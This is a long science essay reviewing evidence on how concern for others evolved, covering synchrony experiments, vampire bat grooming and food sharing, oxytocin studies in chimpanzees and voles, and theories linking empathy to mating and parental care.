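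The extra helpfulness also appears to be selective. In *Social Effects of Movement Synchrony*, Cirelli, Wan and Trainor (2016) first showed 48 infants a scene in which two experimenters behaved either as friends or as separate individuals. Infants who then bounced in time with one of them were more helpful to the other only if the two had seemed to be friends. A good mood from bouncing is unlikely to explain this, because it should make infants more helpful to anyone. They seem to treat synchrony as a sign of who is on their side. That would make a partner matter to them, as the claim requires, but it does not mean that they want the partner to do well.

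### Sixty experiments

Rennung and Göritz combined 60 experiments, half of which had 48 participants or fewer. The overall effect size was 0.48, so the average person who had moved in time with others scored higher than about 68% of people in the comparison groups. The effect was similar for attitudes such as liking, trust and closeness (0.49) and for behaviour (0.45).

The results depended heavily on whether the experimenter knew which group a participant was in or what the experiment was meant to show. Rennung and Göritz counted an experimenter as blind if they knew at most one of these or were out of the room.

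| Effect of synchrony (g) | Blind experimenter | Not blind | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.31 (11 experiments) | 0.60 (27) | 0.29 (10) |
| Behaviour | 0.07 (9) | 0.63 (17) | 0.44 (9) |

When experimenters were blinded, the effect on attitudes shrank but remained statistically significant, while the effect on behaviour could easily have been zero. Experimenters who aren't blinded may be friendlier to the group they expect to cooperate. This is a particular problem in experiments on helping, because the experimenter is often the person who needs help.

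Synchrony may still have a small effect on behaviour, because the confidence interval for the nine blind experiments ran from −0.19 to 0.33. The results also varied. In one experiment with 18 people, those who had drummed in time with an experimenter helped her much more (1.26), but in another with 120 people, there was no difference in helping (−0.03).

Some of the figures in the analysis are hard to interpret. The analysis gives an effect of only 0.09 for the first study of bouncing infants, although the infants had clearly helped more after synchronous bouncing than after random bouncing. This is probably because Rennung and Göritz compared synchrony, where possible, with movement in exact alternation, which had also made the infants more helpful.

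"Behaviour" is also a broad category that includes remembering a partner's face and conforming to the group, and Rennung and Göritz acknowledge that conformity can harm outsiders. In a 2011 experiment, Valdesolo and DeSteno did look for something like concern. They reported more compassion and helping among people who had moved in time with a partner, with an effect on behaviour of 0.72. But the experiment had only 69 participants, and the experimenter was not blind.

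### The dispute over expectations

In *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research*, Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022) suspect that expectations explain much of the effect. Experimenters may influence participants without meaning to, and participants may feel closer after moving together because they expect to.

To test the second possibility, they described Wiltermuth and Heath's campus walk to 216 people who had not taken part and asked them how the walkers would feel. These people predicted that those who had walked in step would feel more connected, more trusting and more like a team, but no happier. The original walkers had reported the same pattern.

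Atwood and colleagues also cite failed replications. Schachner and a colleague twice repeated Wiltermuth and Heath's third experiment, using blind experimenters, and found that synchrony did not increase cooperation, conformity or trust.

Tunçgenç, Bamford and colleagues (2023), in *The Synchrony-Prosociality Link Cannot Be Explained Away as Expectancy Effect*, reply that people may expect synchrony to bring them closer because it does. Correctly predicting that a hug will be comforting doesn't make the comfort a placebo. They add that imagining an experience can have some of the same effects as having it, and that students may have guessed what the survey was about.

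They also point to experiments in which the experimenter could hardly have influenced the result. In one, participants moved in virtual reality alongside avatars that moved either in or out of time with them. Neither the participants nor the experimenter knew the condition. Participants felt closer to the avatars that moved in time with them, although some newer measures showed no effect. In another, 12-month-old infants tended to prefer puppets that had moved in time with them. In the 2016 study of infants and friends, one experimenter bounced with the infant and a different one needed help.

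The virtual-reality experiment is good evidence that synchrony affects feelings of closeness, and the puppet study shows that infants take an interest in whoever moves with them. But neither involved helping anyone, so the reply's evidence about helping comes mainly from the bouncing studies.

The puppet studies also suggest that infants learn to prefer synchrony, since 9-month-olds had no preference for the puppets that kept time with them. Tunçgenç and colleagues think infants learn this from their caregivers, who often imitate them and match their timing. If so, infants may have learned that people who move with them tend to look after them. Synchrony would then be a sign of an existing relationship, and could make an infant friendlier to a stranger without having created the infant's bond with its parents.

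Todoriki, Yu and Myowa (2026), in *Revisiting the Prosocial Effect of Interpersonal Synchrony in Infants*, tried to repeat the bouncing result in Japan with 36 infants aged 15 months. They measured helping before and after 140 seconds of bouncing. In each trial, an experimenter dropped an object, looked at it, reached for it, then looked back and forth between the object and the infant. Neither the infants who had bounced in time with her nor those who had bounced out of time helped significantly more after bouncing than before.

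This is weak evidence against the effect, because many of the infants never helped. Before the bouncing, the infants helped in only 21% of trials, compared with 56% in an earlier Japanese study that used a different task. Todoriki and colleagues, who collected their data in late 2020, suspect that infants who had met few strangers during the pandemic were wary of the experimenter. With 18 infants in each group, the researchers could also have missed a moderate effect.

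Todoriki and colleagues did find that after synchronous bouncing, helping increased more in infants whose parents had described them as prone to fear and distress. Bouncing together may have made these infants less afraid, letting them act on a wish to help that they already had. But the researchers tested six correlations in a small sample, so this one may well be due to chance.

### How much strict entrainment can explain

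Strict entrainment in animals does not support the claim that coordination makes partners care about each other. Fireflies and fiddler crabs can keep time without caring about each other, and katydids may keep time because they are competing.

In people, the evidence supports a modest effect of moving together on liking and closeness. It is much less certain that people who have moved together help each other more, and there is very little evidence that they become more concerned for each other's welfare. In many of the experiments, participants did not adjust to each other's movements. They often followed a metronome or a song, and in some experiments they sat still while a brush stroked their cheek in time with a brush on someone else's. Even a large effect in these experiments would not show that adjusting to a partner brings people closer.

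Friends who walk in step may have been friends first, so their synchrony does not show that moving together creates concern. *Work together, move together* (2025) reports that cooperation and rapport promote synchrony.

Romero-Naranjo (2026), in *Beyond unison*, proposes that making music together shows people which partners they can rely on. If one person stops while everyone is clapping the same beat, nobody notices, but when each person has a different part, the others can tell who missed a beat. If this is right, people should later cooperate most with those who kept their part going when others faltered, whereas blurring between self and other should make them favour everyone in the group about equally. Nobody has tested this prediction. If it holds, making music together builds trust in particular partners, which can exist without concern for them.

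Other kinds of joint activity may have as large an effect as synchrony. Rennung and Göritz found that synchrony had a larger effect than every kind of comparison except tasks in which people interacted in some other way, such as solving a puzzle together. Only four experiments compared the two directly, so the estimate is rough. But if solving a puzzle together brings people as close as moving in time does, a shared rhythm is not essential. The claim about coordination then has to rest mostly on looser exchanges, such as grooming, in which each partner responds to what the other does.

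## How do grooming and food sharing turn strangers into partners?

Observing animals that have known each other for years reveals little about how their bond began, so researchers have to bring strangers together and watch. They have done this most thoroughly with female common vampire bats, which feed on blood and share it even with unrelated companions.

In *Social Grooming in Bats* (2015), Carter and Leffer note that nearly a fifth of vampire bats fail to feed on a given night, and that a bat can starve in under 72 hours. A bat that has fed can regurgitate some blood for a hungry companion, which licks it from the donor's mouth. Ants pass food to each other in much the same way, so sharing food does not by itself imply a bond between individuals.

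Vampire bats also groom each other unusually often. Carter and Leffer compared them with four other group-living bat species in captivity and found that vampire bats spent 3.7% of their waking time grooming others, about 14 times as much as the other species. A greater need for cleaning probably doesn't explain the difference, because none of the bats had external parasites and the vampire bats did not groom themselves significantly more than the others did. Carter and Leffer suggest that vampire bats use grooming to maintain the relationships that get them fed.

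### Introducing strangers

In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) followed food-sharing relationships from the start. They caught 19 adult females at Tolé in Panama and 8 at Las Pavas, about 215 km away, so bats from the two sites had almost certainly never met.

In each trial, the researchers kept one bat without food for a night and a day. They returned it to its fed companions for an hour and filmed them in infrared. They measured blood sharing by how long the hungry bat licked another bat's mouth, and weighed the hungry bat to check that it had eaten. It gained about 51 milligrams for each minute of licking.

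After preliminary trials with the Tolé bats alone, the researchers ran 638 trials over 15 months. In the first 106, they housed a Las Pavas bat in a small cage with either one or three bats from Tolé. For the other 532, they put both groups into one large flight cage with 14 younger bats born in captivity.

New grooming relationships were much more common than new food-sharing relationships. Grooming developed in 51.9% of 1,008 possible new relationships. Food sharing developed in 10.8% of 996, counting "A feeds B" and "B feeds A" separately.

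Bats tended to groom each other before they first shared food. Observers saw this order in 40% of the new food-sharing pairs, compared with the 12% expected if the order had been random. The true figure is probably higher, because the cameras covered less than 2% of the time in which the bats could have groomed.

The more one bat groomed another, the more likely the second bat was to feed the first later. In pairs that went on to share food, the chance that a bat would groom its future donor rose from trial to trial until the donor first fed it, then levelled off. Among adults who had been strangers, grooming also increased in pairs that never shared food, but more slowly.

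Gifts also tended to go both ways. Thirteen pairs of former strangers fed each other, while random giving would have produced about five such pairs. Relatedness did not explain this pattern.

### Raising the stakes

Carter and colleagues take these results as support for the *raising-the-stakes model*, which Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt proposed in 1998. An animal begins with a small favour, so it loses little if the other animal does not return it. If the other does return it, the first gives more next time.

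A made-up example shows the advantage of grooming first. Suppose only one stranger in ten would make a reliable partner, and a bat uses 1 unit of energy to give blood and 0.02 units for a grooming session. A bat that gives blood to ten strangers wastes nine gifts, or 9 units. If it first grooms each stranger ten times, it uses 100 × 0.02 = 2 units, and can then give blood only to the one that grooms it back.

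Grooming can help a bat choose a partner only if it reveals who will share food. A bat could return grooming, which takes little effort, and still not share its food. The bats in the experiment developed nearly five times as many grooming relationships as food-sharing ones, so a bat's willingness to groom is only weak evidence that it will share food. A cautious bat would still have to risk a first gift of food.

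Before this experiment, there was little evidence for the model in animals. Wild male chimpanzees groomed each other more and more after the death of their alpha male, as if they were testing new relationships. But Carter and colleagues point out that the males may have become less wary of everyone as the danger of violence passed.

Strangers started sharing food sooner in isolated pairs than in groups of four, where bats mostly fed companions they already knew. In those groups, 6 of 11 possible relationships between familiar bats involved food, compared with 2 of 20 between strangers. These results fit poorly with two other explanations, that bats feed those that smell like themselves or those that behave like themselves. In either case, bats should have started sharing at once, and more often when they had more companions to choose from.

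The link between grooming and food sharing was stronger in the small cages, where every bat was close to every other, than in the flight cage. If the link arose because bats groom and feed whoever is nearest, it should have weakened or disappeared in the small cages.

However, the researchers did not control how much the bats groomed. Two bats that were becoming comfortable together might have groomed more and later shared food without the grooming causing the sharing. Even if grooming does lead to food sharing, the experiment doesn't show that a bat would stop giving to a partner that gave nothing back. Carter and colleagues say that future experiments should prevent particular partners from returning favours and see whether the other bat then invests less. They recommend testing this on new relationships, because long-standing partners are less likely to react to a single missed return.

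### First impressions and time together

*Long-term cooperative relationships among vampire bats are not strongly predicted by their initial interactions* (Carter, Ripperger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether bats decide quickly whom they like but take months to act on it. The study used existing video of the strangers' first six hours together in the small cages. Most meetings were friendly, with at least one bat sniffing or licking the other in 30 of 35 pairs, and only 3 pairs had any aggression. Neither friendliness nor aggression clearly predicted how much the bats groomed or fed each other over the next ten months.

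Friendlier meetings tended to precede more grooming, but the researchers had long-term records for only 26 of the pairs. In a second study, which gives a better estimate, they fitted 20 other females with sensors that recorded which bats were close together during their first day in a flight cage. Among the 133 pairs of strangers, time in contact on that day explained only about 0.6% to 3% of the variation in grooming over the following months.

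First meetings may still have had some influence, and the bats in the first study could have heard each other's calls before they met. But relationships must have depended mostly on what happened later, or on something that contact time does not measure.

Spending time together seems to help turn strangers into partners. For *Forced proximity promotes the formation of enduring cooperative relationships in vampire bats*, Razik, Brown and Carter (2022) brought together 21 females from three distant sites. The bats shared a flight cage for six weeks. The researchers then randomly divided them into groups of three, one bat from each site, and kept each group in a small cage for a week before returning all the bats to the flight cage for nine weeks. Grooming rose more in the 21 pairs that had shared a small cage than in the 126 pairs of former strangers that had not. By the 2024 study's estimate,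 the week together more than tripled a pair's later grooming.

Because the groups were random, this is good evidence that a shared week caused the closer relationships. Razik and colleagues compare this result to the finding that college students placed in the same room by chance are more likely to be friends after graduation.

The bats may have grown attached because they groomed each other during the week or because they became familiar, and only the first explanation would support the claim that coordinated behaviour makes partners matter to each other. Pairs that groomed more in the small cages did not clearly show a larger increase afterwards, although with only 21 pairs the researchers could easily have missed such an effect. Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, because bats that live equally close together differ greatly in how much they help each other. Separating the two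 explanations would require an experiment in which some caged pairs can touch and others can only see, hear and smell each other.

The resulting relationships extend beyond the place where they formed. Ripperger and Carter (2021), in *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, put sensors on 50 wild females, 23 of which had just spent 21 months in captivity. The bats left their roost separately, but those that had groomed and fed each other more in captivity met more often while hunting, even after accounting for kinship. Half of these meetings lasted a second or less, so the sensor data reveal little about what the bats did together. Still, a preference for the same partners both in captivity and while hunting fits the definition of a bond.

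### The caring-touch hypothesis

None of these studies shows what happens inside an animal as the bond forms. Griesser, Bennett and colleagues, in *The power of caring touch* (2025), propose a mechanism based on oxytocin and vasotocin, two closely related hormones. Mammals have vasopressin in place of vasotocin. In early vertebrates, these hormones helped to regulate water balance and metabolism, and Griesser and colleagues think that they later took on a role in social behaviour. Their *caring-touch hypothesis* describes a loop:

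1. One animal grooms or huddles against another, and nerve endings in the skin respond to the gentle touch.
2. Their signals reach the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that makes the hormones.
3. The hormones reduce fear and aggression, and make the animal pay more attention to its companion and remember it better.
4. The animal becomes friendlier to this companion, and the bond between them strengthens.
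5. Bonded animals spend more time close together, so they touch more, and more of the hormones enter the blood.

Cold, thirst, giving birth and producing milk can also raise hormone levels and so start the loop. Griesser and colleagues think that the loop first supported reproduction and survival, and that long parental care in particular prepared animals for other lasting bonds.

They distinguish these bonds from brief cooperation for an immediate benefit, such as grooming among impala. They say impala groom each other to remove parasites, while many primates groom to strengthen a relationship. Grooming may therefore do little to create concern for others in a species where each animal benefits immediately.

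The loop could explain why touch makes animals friendlier, but Griesser and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why animals prefer a few partners. They suggest that partners work together better as they learn each other's habits, so replacing a partner means losing that advantage. This gives each animal a stake in the other, though it does not necessarily wish the other well.

To illustrate the hypothesis, Griesser and colleagues compare six species of African mole-rat, a burrowing rodent:

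| Mole-rat | Colony size | How often they touch | Oxytocin level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naked | 2–250 | High | High |
| Damaraland | 2–41 | High | Unknown |
| Ansell's | 2–16 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Common | 2–20 | Moderate | Unknown |
| Cape | Solitary | Low | Low |
| Silvery | Solitary | Low | Unknown |

Oxytocin is higher in species that touch more, as the hypothesis predicts, but Griesser and colleagues have oxytocin levels for only three of the species. Even if touch and oxytocin were unrelated, three species would rank in the same order on both one time in six. Species that live in larger groups also have more companions to touch, so both touch and oxytocin could depend on some other feature of group life.

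The oxytocin figures may also not be levels circulating in the body, although Griesser and colleagues describe them that way. Judging by their titles, the two papers they cite for the figures are about where oxytocin binds in the brain and which brain cells contain it.

### Oxytocin in wild chimpanzees

Chimpanzees offer a more direct test, because researchers can measure oxytocin in their urine after they groom. Catherine Crockford and colleagues did this with wild chimpanzees in 2013. *Endogenous peripheral oxytocin measures can give insight into the dynamics of social relationships* summarises their finding that oxytocin was higher after at least ten minutes of grooming with a bond partner than after resting, but not after grooming with a chimpanzee that was not a bond partner. According to *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship*, the effect depended on how close the bond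 was, whether or not the two were related or sexually interested in each other.

This fits the later part of the loop, in which bonded animals groom and release more oxytocin, but it makes the beginning harder to explain. If grooming an animal that is not yet a partner does not raise oxytocin, the hormone cannot easily turn that animal into a partner. Grooming may have to continue for weeks before it raises oxytocin, or something else may start the process.

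Roman Wittig and colleagues reported in 2014 that wild chimpanzees had more oxytocin in their urine after sharing food than after grooming or after feeding together without sharing. The effect of sharing food, unlike that of grooming, did not depend on whether the two chimpanzees already had a bond. Sharing food might therefore help to start a bond that grooming then maintains. Among the vampire bats, however, grooming usually came before food sharing.

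Both chimpanzee studies are observational. The animals chose when to groom and share, so a friendly mood might have both led them to share and raised their oxytocin. Oxytocin in urine comes from the blood and may not reflect how much the brain releases.

### Voles without the oxytocin receptor

If oxytocin is essential to the loop, animals that cannot respond to it normally should not form bonds. Researchers usually test this in prairie voles, small North American rodents that form lasting bonds with their mates. Earlier studies had found that extra oxytocin makes voles bond faster, and that they do not bond when given drugs that block the oxytocin receptor, the molecule through which the hormone mainly acts on cells.

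In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used gene editing to breed three lines of prairie voles without a working oxytocin receptor. They housed each vole with a member of the opposite sex for seven days, then let it choose between that partner and a stranger. Males and females of all three lines preferred to huddle with their partner, much as normal voles did. Voles without the receptor also looked after their young, although the mothers raised fewer and lighter pups, probably because the mothers released less milk.

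These results may conflict with the earlier studies because the drugs used in those studies also affected other receptors. Alternatively, voles that lack the oxytocin receptor from conception may develop another way of bonding. Berendzen and colleagues found no sign that the voles made more oxytocin or vasopressin to compensate, but could not rule out subtler changes. Oxytocin can also act on a vasopressin receptor, which these voles still had.

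Later work found that the oxytocin receptor does affect how quickly bonds form. In Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues' *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles* (2025), voles without the receptor showed a weaker preference for their mate after a short time together, but still formed a preference if they had longer.

Friendships between voles of the same sex are more like those between grooming partners, and the oxytocin receptor seems to matter more in them. Alexis Black, Annaliese Beery and colleagues tested these friendships in *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships* (2025). Sanders, writing for the University of California, reports that normal voles preferred a companion to a stranger after a day together. Voles without the receptor showed no preference after a day, though most had formed one after a week.

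The researchers then put established companions into a set of connected rooms with other voles. Normal voles stayed near their companion at first, then began to mix with the others. Voles without the receptor mixed straight away. Females without the receptor also pressed a lever more often to reach their mate than to reach a stranger, but they pressed no more often for a friend than for a stranger.

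Brain tissue from these voles released less oxytocin than normal, so they were not compensating for the missing receptor by releasing more of the hormone. But the neuroscientist Zoe Donaldson, who was not involved in the study, warned in The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships* that nobody knows how far a brain adapts when it lacks a gene from the start.

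These results count against a simple version of the caring-touch loop, in which no bond can form without oxytocin acting on its own receptor. Oxytocin seems to make bonds form faster and to make friendships more selective. Part of this selectivity is aggression towards strangers, which was lower in voles without the receptor. The hormone that helps an animal keep its friends may therefore also make it less friendly to others.

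### Trade or care?

Most of the vole tests measure whether a vole wants to be near its partner. It might want this for warmth, or because the partner is familiar and safe, without caring about the partner's welfare. The vampire bats come closer to showing concern because they give up food, but they often get food in return.

Several studies found behaviour that looks like trade. Bats fed those that had groomed and fed them, and stopped increasing their grooming once the other bat had given them blood. Voles may also change friends in return for food. The Transmitter describes unpublished work from Thomas McHugh's laboratory in Japan in which voles watched a less favoured companion press a lever that fed them both. They came to prefer that companion if their old friend did not reward them in the same way.

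Two animals can exchange help without either keeping track of what the other has done. Rats will pull a tray to bring food to a partner that has fed them, but this need not be a returned favour. Carter, Ripperger and colleagues explain that in later experiments, the smell of a partner pulling a tray was enough to make a rat help, even if that partner had not helped it. The bats' relationships take months to develop, and they survive a change of place, so they probably depend on more than a momentary cue.

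Other findings look more like care, though they also fit trade. Donors often start the exchange by approaching and grooming the hungry bat, and Razik and colleagues describe grooming as something that bats direct to individuals in need. A good trader would also be expected to help bats in need, because trade works best when each animal gives while the other is hungry. A meal that a well-fed bat can spare may save a starving one.

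Long-standing partners are also less strict about having favours returned, like the familiar male bonobos that groomed each other less evenly. They may care about each other or have learned that their partner will eventually reciprocate.

Carter and colleagues propose an experiment in which researchers prevent a bat's partner from reciprocating. This would help but might not settle the question. A bat that kept giving could be acting from habit or still expecting repayment. If it stopped, it might have cared about its partner but lost interest once the grooming that maintained their bond ended.

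A better test would separate the partner's welfare from anything the helper could gain. For example, a bat could learn to press a lever that releases blood into another cage, where its partner cannot touch it or tell who sent the food. A bat that wants only food in return, or company, would have no reason to press. One that cares about its partner should press when the partner is hungry and stop once the partner has eaten, even if someone else fed it. It should also press less when the other cage is empty, which would help to rule out habit. The bat might still press only to stop the hungry partner's unpleasant calls, so the researchers would also have to let it move out of earshot and see whether it stays to help.

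## Did concern for others begin with mating and parental care?

Grooming and food sharing can turn adult strangers into partners, but only if the animals can already respond to another individual. That ability may have come from one of two older activities, either mating, which requires animals to find each other and coordinate what they do, or parental care, which requires parents to notice what their young need.

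### The communicative gene hypothesis

The psychologist Ross Buck and the geneticist Benson Ginsburg traced empathy back to the earliest communication between organisms. They set out their *communicative gene hypothesis* in a 1991 chapter and developed it in another in 1997, and Buck returned to it in *Behavior Genetics* in 2011. The hypothesis involves two inherited abilities, producing displays (outward signs of an inner state, such as a growl or a scent) and *preattunement* (a readiness to notice displays and respond to them).

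Buck and VanLear (2002), in *Verbal and Nonverbal Communication*, explain how the abilities to display an emotion and to respond to it could evolve together. If animals do better when their companions know they are afraid, those whose fear shows most clearly will leave more offspring, and over many generations their fearful behaviour will become a recognisable display. Animals that respond appropriately to the display will also do better, so the species' senses will become tuned to it.

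Buck and Ginsburg thought that this kind of communication occurs in all living things. Some of the simplest examples come from sex. Baker's yeast, a single-celled fungus, has two mating types. Each releases a chemical, and cells of the other type detect it and grow towards its source until the two cells fuse. The cells are attuned to each other, although they have no minds. Buck and Ginsburg saw empathy as a much later form of the same attunement. Buck (2017), in *Spontaneous communication and infant imitation*, claims that attunement also underlies synchrony between people.

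If the hypothesis is right, animals should need little or no learning to produce emotional displays or respond to them. Buck and VanLear cite evidence for the first part of this prediction, namely the similarity of facial expressions across cultures and the expressions of newborns and deaf-blind infants.

The evidence about responding is less clear. In the 1960s, Robert Miller and colleagues tested pairs of rhesus monkeys. One monkey could see a signal that warned of an electric shock but could not prevent it. The other had a lever that would spare them both, but could see only the first monkey's face on a screen. Normal monkeys learned to avoid the shocks together. Monkeys that had grown up in isolation could not use their partner's expressions, so any inborn readiness to respond was not enough without early company. This result fits poorly with the "bright line" that Buck and VanLear draw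 between inborn and learned responses.

### Signals between enemies

Signals and responses can also evolve together when one side exploits the other. Females of some *Photuris* fireflies imitate the flashes that females of other species use to answer their males, then eat the males that approach. The male's response is as inborn as it is in real courtship. John Krebs and Richard Dawkins argued in 1984 that this conflict is common, with senders evolving to manipulate receivers and receivers evolving to detect what senders would benefit from hiding.

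Buck and VanLear allow for some deception by distinguishing *spontaneous* displays, which come from a real inner state, from *pseudo-spontaneous* ones, which the sender produces on purpose, like an actor's tears. A spontaneous display cannot be false, on their definition, because without the inner state there would be no display. But a *Photuris* female's flash fits neither category, because it is false even though she probably doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

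Even an honest signal need not lead to concern. Buck and VanLear borrow the philosopher George Herbert Mead's example of two fighting dogs that circle each other and respond instantly to every sign of advance or retreat. Each dog uses this close attunement to bite the other.

Attunement can explain how one animal registers another's state, but not why it would want the other to do well. Selection is more likely to favour that desire when the animal itself benefits from the other's welfare. In some species, mates benefit from each other's welfare, though often only briefly.

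### How long a mate's welfare matters

Hamlets are small reef fish that produce both eggs and sperm. Eggs take much more energy to make, so each fish would do best to fertilise its partner's eggs and save its own for another partner. Instead, the two fish trade. One releases a few eggs for the other to fertilise, then they swap roles, and they repeat this until their eggs run out.

Suppose each fish has 100 eggs. If one released them all at once, its partner could fertilise them and leave, and the first fish would have nothing left to trade. If it releases 20 at a time, a partner that cheats fertilises only 20 eggs and gives up the chance to fertilise the other 80.

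While two fish are trading eggs, each benefits if its partner stays alive and well. At the start, a healthy partner offers the chance to fertilise 100 eggs. This falls to 20 before the last exchange and to none afterwards, unless the two meet again. Griesser and colleagues put egg trading in the same category as grooming among impala.

Many male insects and spiders give the female food when they mate. A male hangingfly brings a dead insect, and if it is small, the female stops mating when she has finished eating. If it is large, he may take back what is left once he has transferred enough sperm, and offer it to another female. If the meal helps the female to lay more of his eggs, he has a stake in how well she eats, but only until she has laid them. Some male nursery-web spiders wrap a seed or the remains of old prey in silk instead of a meal, and the female may start mating before she discovers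 what is inside.

Sexual cannibalism looks more like self-sacrifice. A male redback spider somersaults onto the female's fangs while they mate, and she often eats him. Maydianne Andrade reported in 1996 that males that were eaten mated for longer than those that survived and fertilised about twice as many eggs. A male redback is unlikely to find a second mate, so he loses little by dying. He benefits if the female lives to lay his eggs, but she gains nothing from his survival once she has his sperm. Male praying mantises usually approach a female cautiously and try to get away afterwards.

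Burying beetles cooperate for longer. A male and a female bury a dead mouse or bird, feed the larvae that hatch beside it, and defend them against other beetles. Each parent benefits if the other stays healthy, because the larvae need food and protection. The male usually leaves after several days, while the female stays until the larvae crawl away to pupate. After that, neither parent benefits from the other's health.

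The parents' interests conflict even while they are together. On a large carcass, the male may release a scent to attract a second female, whose young would compete with the first female's. Anne-Katrin Eggert and Scott Sakaluk reported in 1995 that the first female pushes and bites him while he does this. If one parent disappears, the other often does more for the larvae, so the parents seem to respond to the state of the brood more than to each other.

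A mate's welfare can matter for years in species that form lasting pairs. Tamarins are small monkeys that form such pairs, and strongly bonded pairs have more oxytocin than weakly bonded ones (Seyfarth and Cheney, 2014, *Affiliation, Empathy, and the Origins of Theory of Mind*). But tamarin fathers also carry their infants, so it is hard to tell whether the bond comes from mating or from raising young together.

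### From helpless young to strangers

A parent has a lasting stake in its young from the start. *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain* points out that birds and mammals that respond to their offspring's needs keep more of them alive than indifferent parents do. Darwin and de Waal both thought that concern for others began with parental care. The psychologist Stephanie Preston proposed in 2013 how it could have extended to strangers.

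Preston compares human rescues to a mother rat retrieving a pup that has strayed from the nest. The mother will also retrieve pups that are not hers. In a 1969 experiment, mother rats could press a bar to obtain pups, and one carried several hundred to her nest in three hours.

In Preston's model, two opposing brain systems determine whether a rat approaches a pup:

1. In a female that has never given birth, the smell of a pup activates the amygdala and parts of the hypothalamus that make her keep away.
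2. Around the time of birth, hormones prepare another part of the hypothalamus, the medial preoptic area, to respond to pups.
3. This area suppresses the avoidance and activates the dopamine system, which also drives animals towards food and other rewards.
4. The rat approaches the pup and carries it to the nest.

Giving birth is not essential. Females without young also begin to care for pups after living with them for about a week, apparently because they stop being afraid of them. Preston thinks that people have inherited much of the same system, along with areas of the frontal cortex that help them weigh up the situation. A stranger should activate it most strongly when four conditions hold:

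- the stranger is helpless, as an infant is;
- the stranger is visibly distressed;
- the need is immediate;
- the observer knows what to do and expects to be able to do it in time.

These conditions fit many rescues. Someone who would jump into a river after a stranger's toddler may ignore an appeal to help people starving abroad, although the need is greater. A strong swimmer should also be more likely to jump in than a weak one, even if both feel equally sorry for the child. The younger chimpanzee that pushed Peony up to the grooming session saw an immediate problem and had an obvious way to solve it.

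Selection could favour such a broad response if the young a mother meets are usually her own. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy (2009), in *Why Us and Not Them?*, makes this point about early mammals, whose mothers would have benefited from finding every newborn attractive. The two-thirds threshold given earlier for full siblings also applies to offspring, and nearly all the pups in a mother rat's nest are likely to be her own.

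Lambs can walk soon after birth and mix with other lambs in the flock. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb within hours, and usually butts away any other that tries to feed. Parental care therefore does not always extend to strangers. It should be most likely to do so where mothers seldom meet other mothers' young, or where mistakenly rejecting their own would be very harmful.

Similar brain areas may be active in rats and people because both tasks involve motivation or deciding what to do, not because one response evolved from the other. The rat may want the pup to be safe, or she may simply find carrying pups rewarding. Neither her behaviour nor Sober and Wilson's argument about parental motives settles which.

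Preston's conditions also cover only some benevolence. The sick man who gave up his theatre ticket was not responding to anyone's distress. To explain his act, the model would need a further step by which people come to want good things for others who are not in trouble.

### Shared child-rearing

Maternal care may explain why mammals respond to each other's distress, but because every mammal has it, it does not explain why people are so much more interested than other apes in what others think and feel. Hrdy points out that chimpanzee, gorilla and orangutan mothers are more single-mindedly devoted than human mothers, and remain so for longer. If devoted mothering were enough, other apes should be at least as empathetic as people.

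Other apes also seem to have the basic social abilities. Newborn chimpanzees sometimes gaze into faces and imitate expressions, which psychologists used to think only human babies did. Competition does not explain the difference between humans and other apes either, because chimpanzees compete for status at least as much as people do and would also gain from knowing what their rivals were planning.

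Hrdy traces concern for others to shared care of children. She argues that our ancestors' children took so long to grow up that mothers needed help from grandmothers, fathers, older children and others. Other great ape mothers rarely get such help. Zlatev (2012) cites Hrdy for the claim that humans are the only great apes that share food and care for the young in this way. An infant with several possible carers had to keep track of who was willing to look after it, and infants who were better at reading and engaging people would have received more care.

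Stephen Levinson builds on a similar idea to explain how people became able to converse. *The interaction engine* (2022) links shared care to "cuteness selection", the idea that evolution favoured infants who appealed to carers. *The Origin of the Interaction Engine and Its Role in Language Evolution* (2025) suggests that people's ability to read minds may have begun as a generalisation of maternal empathy.

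The infant's side of this account is a better explanation of understanding others than of caring about them. A baby that reads its grandmother's mood to get fed is pursuing its own interest. Concern more likely began with the carers, who have to respond to young that are not their own. Most human helpers were probably relatives, so selection could have favoured their care under Hamilton's rule.

If Hrdy is right, other primates that share infant care should also be unusually helpful. Common marmosets, for example, breed cooperatively, and Griesser and colleagues note that adults offer help without being asked. In 2014, Judith Burkart and colleagues gave groups from 15 primate species, including human children, an apparatus that let one individual bring food within reach of the others without getting any itself. The amount of care infants received from individuals other than their mother predicted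 this helping better than brain size or the strength of social bonds did.

This is some of the best evidence for Hrdy's account, but it depends heavily on people and on marmosets and their close relatives. These monkeys probably inherited shared care from one ancestor, so they are not independent cases. Marmosets are also much worse than chimpanzees at working out what others know. Shared care may therefore make primates more willing to help without making them better at understanding others. In people, that better understanding may have required an ape's brain as well as shared care.

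### Lasting bonds in 12 mammals

Comparing species is the most direct way to tell whether concern for others began with mating or with parental care. In 2012, Seyfarth and Cheney listed 12 mammal species whose members form enduring bonds. Griesser and colleagues point out that in all 12, mothers and offspring stay close for a long time, and adults also bond with unrelated animals. Mates do not form lasting bonds in any of these species, and fathers do not care for the young. Griesser and colleagues conclude that enduring bonds grew out of the bond between mother and offspring rather than the bond between mates.

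The list is good evidence that friendships can evolve without lasting mate bonds. It is weaker evidence that mothering produced those friendships, because mate bonds are rare in mammals. If a tenth of mammal species live in pairs, the chance that 12 species picked at random would all lack mate bonds is 0.9¹² = 0.28, so the result would be unsurprising even if mate bonds had no effect on friendship. It is even less surprising because some species on the list are close relatives, which may have inherited their way of mating from the same ancestor.

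Griesser and colleagues also exclude mate bonds from their definition of enduring bonds, so a species whose animals bonded only with their mates would not count as having them. Lasting mate bonds do not prevent other bonds. Prairie voles form both, though their friendships depend more on the oxytocin receptor than their mate bonds do. A better test would be whether friendships are more common in mammals whose mothers and young stay together for years than in similar species whose mothers and young separate early.

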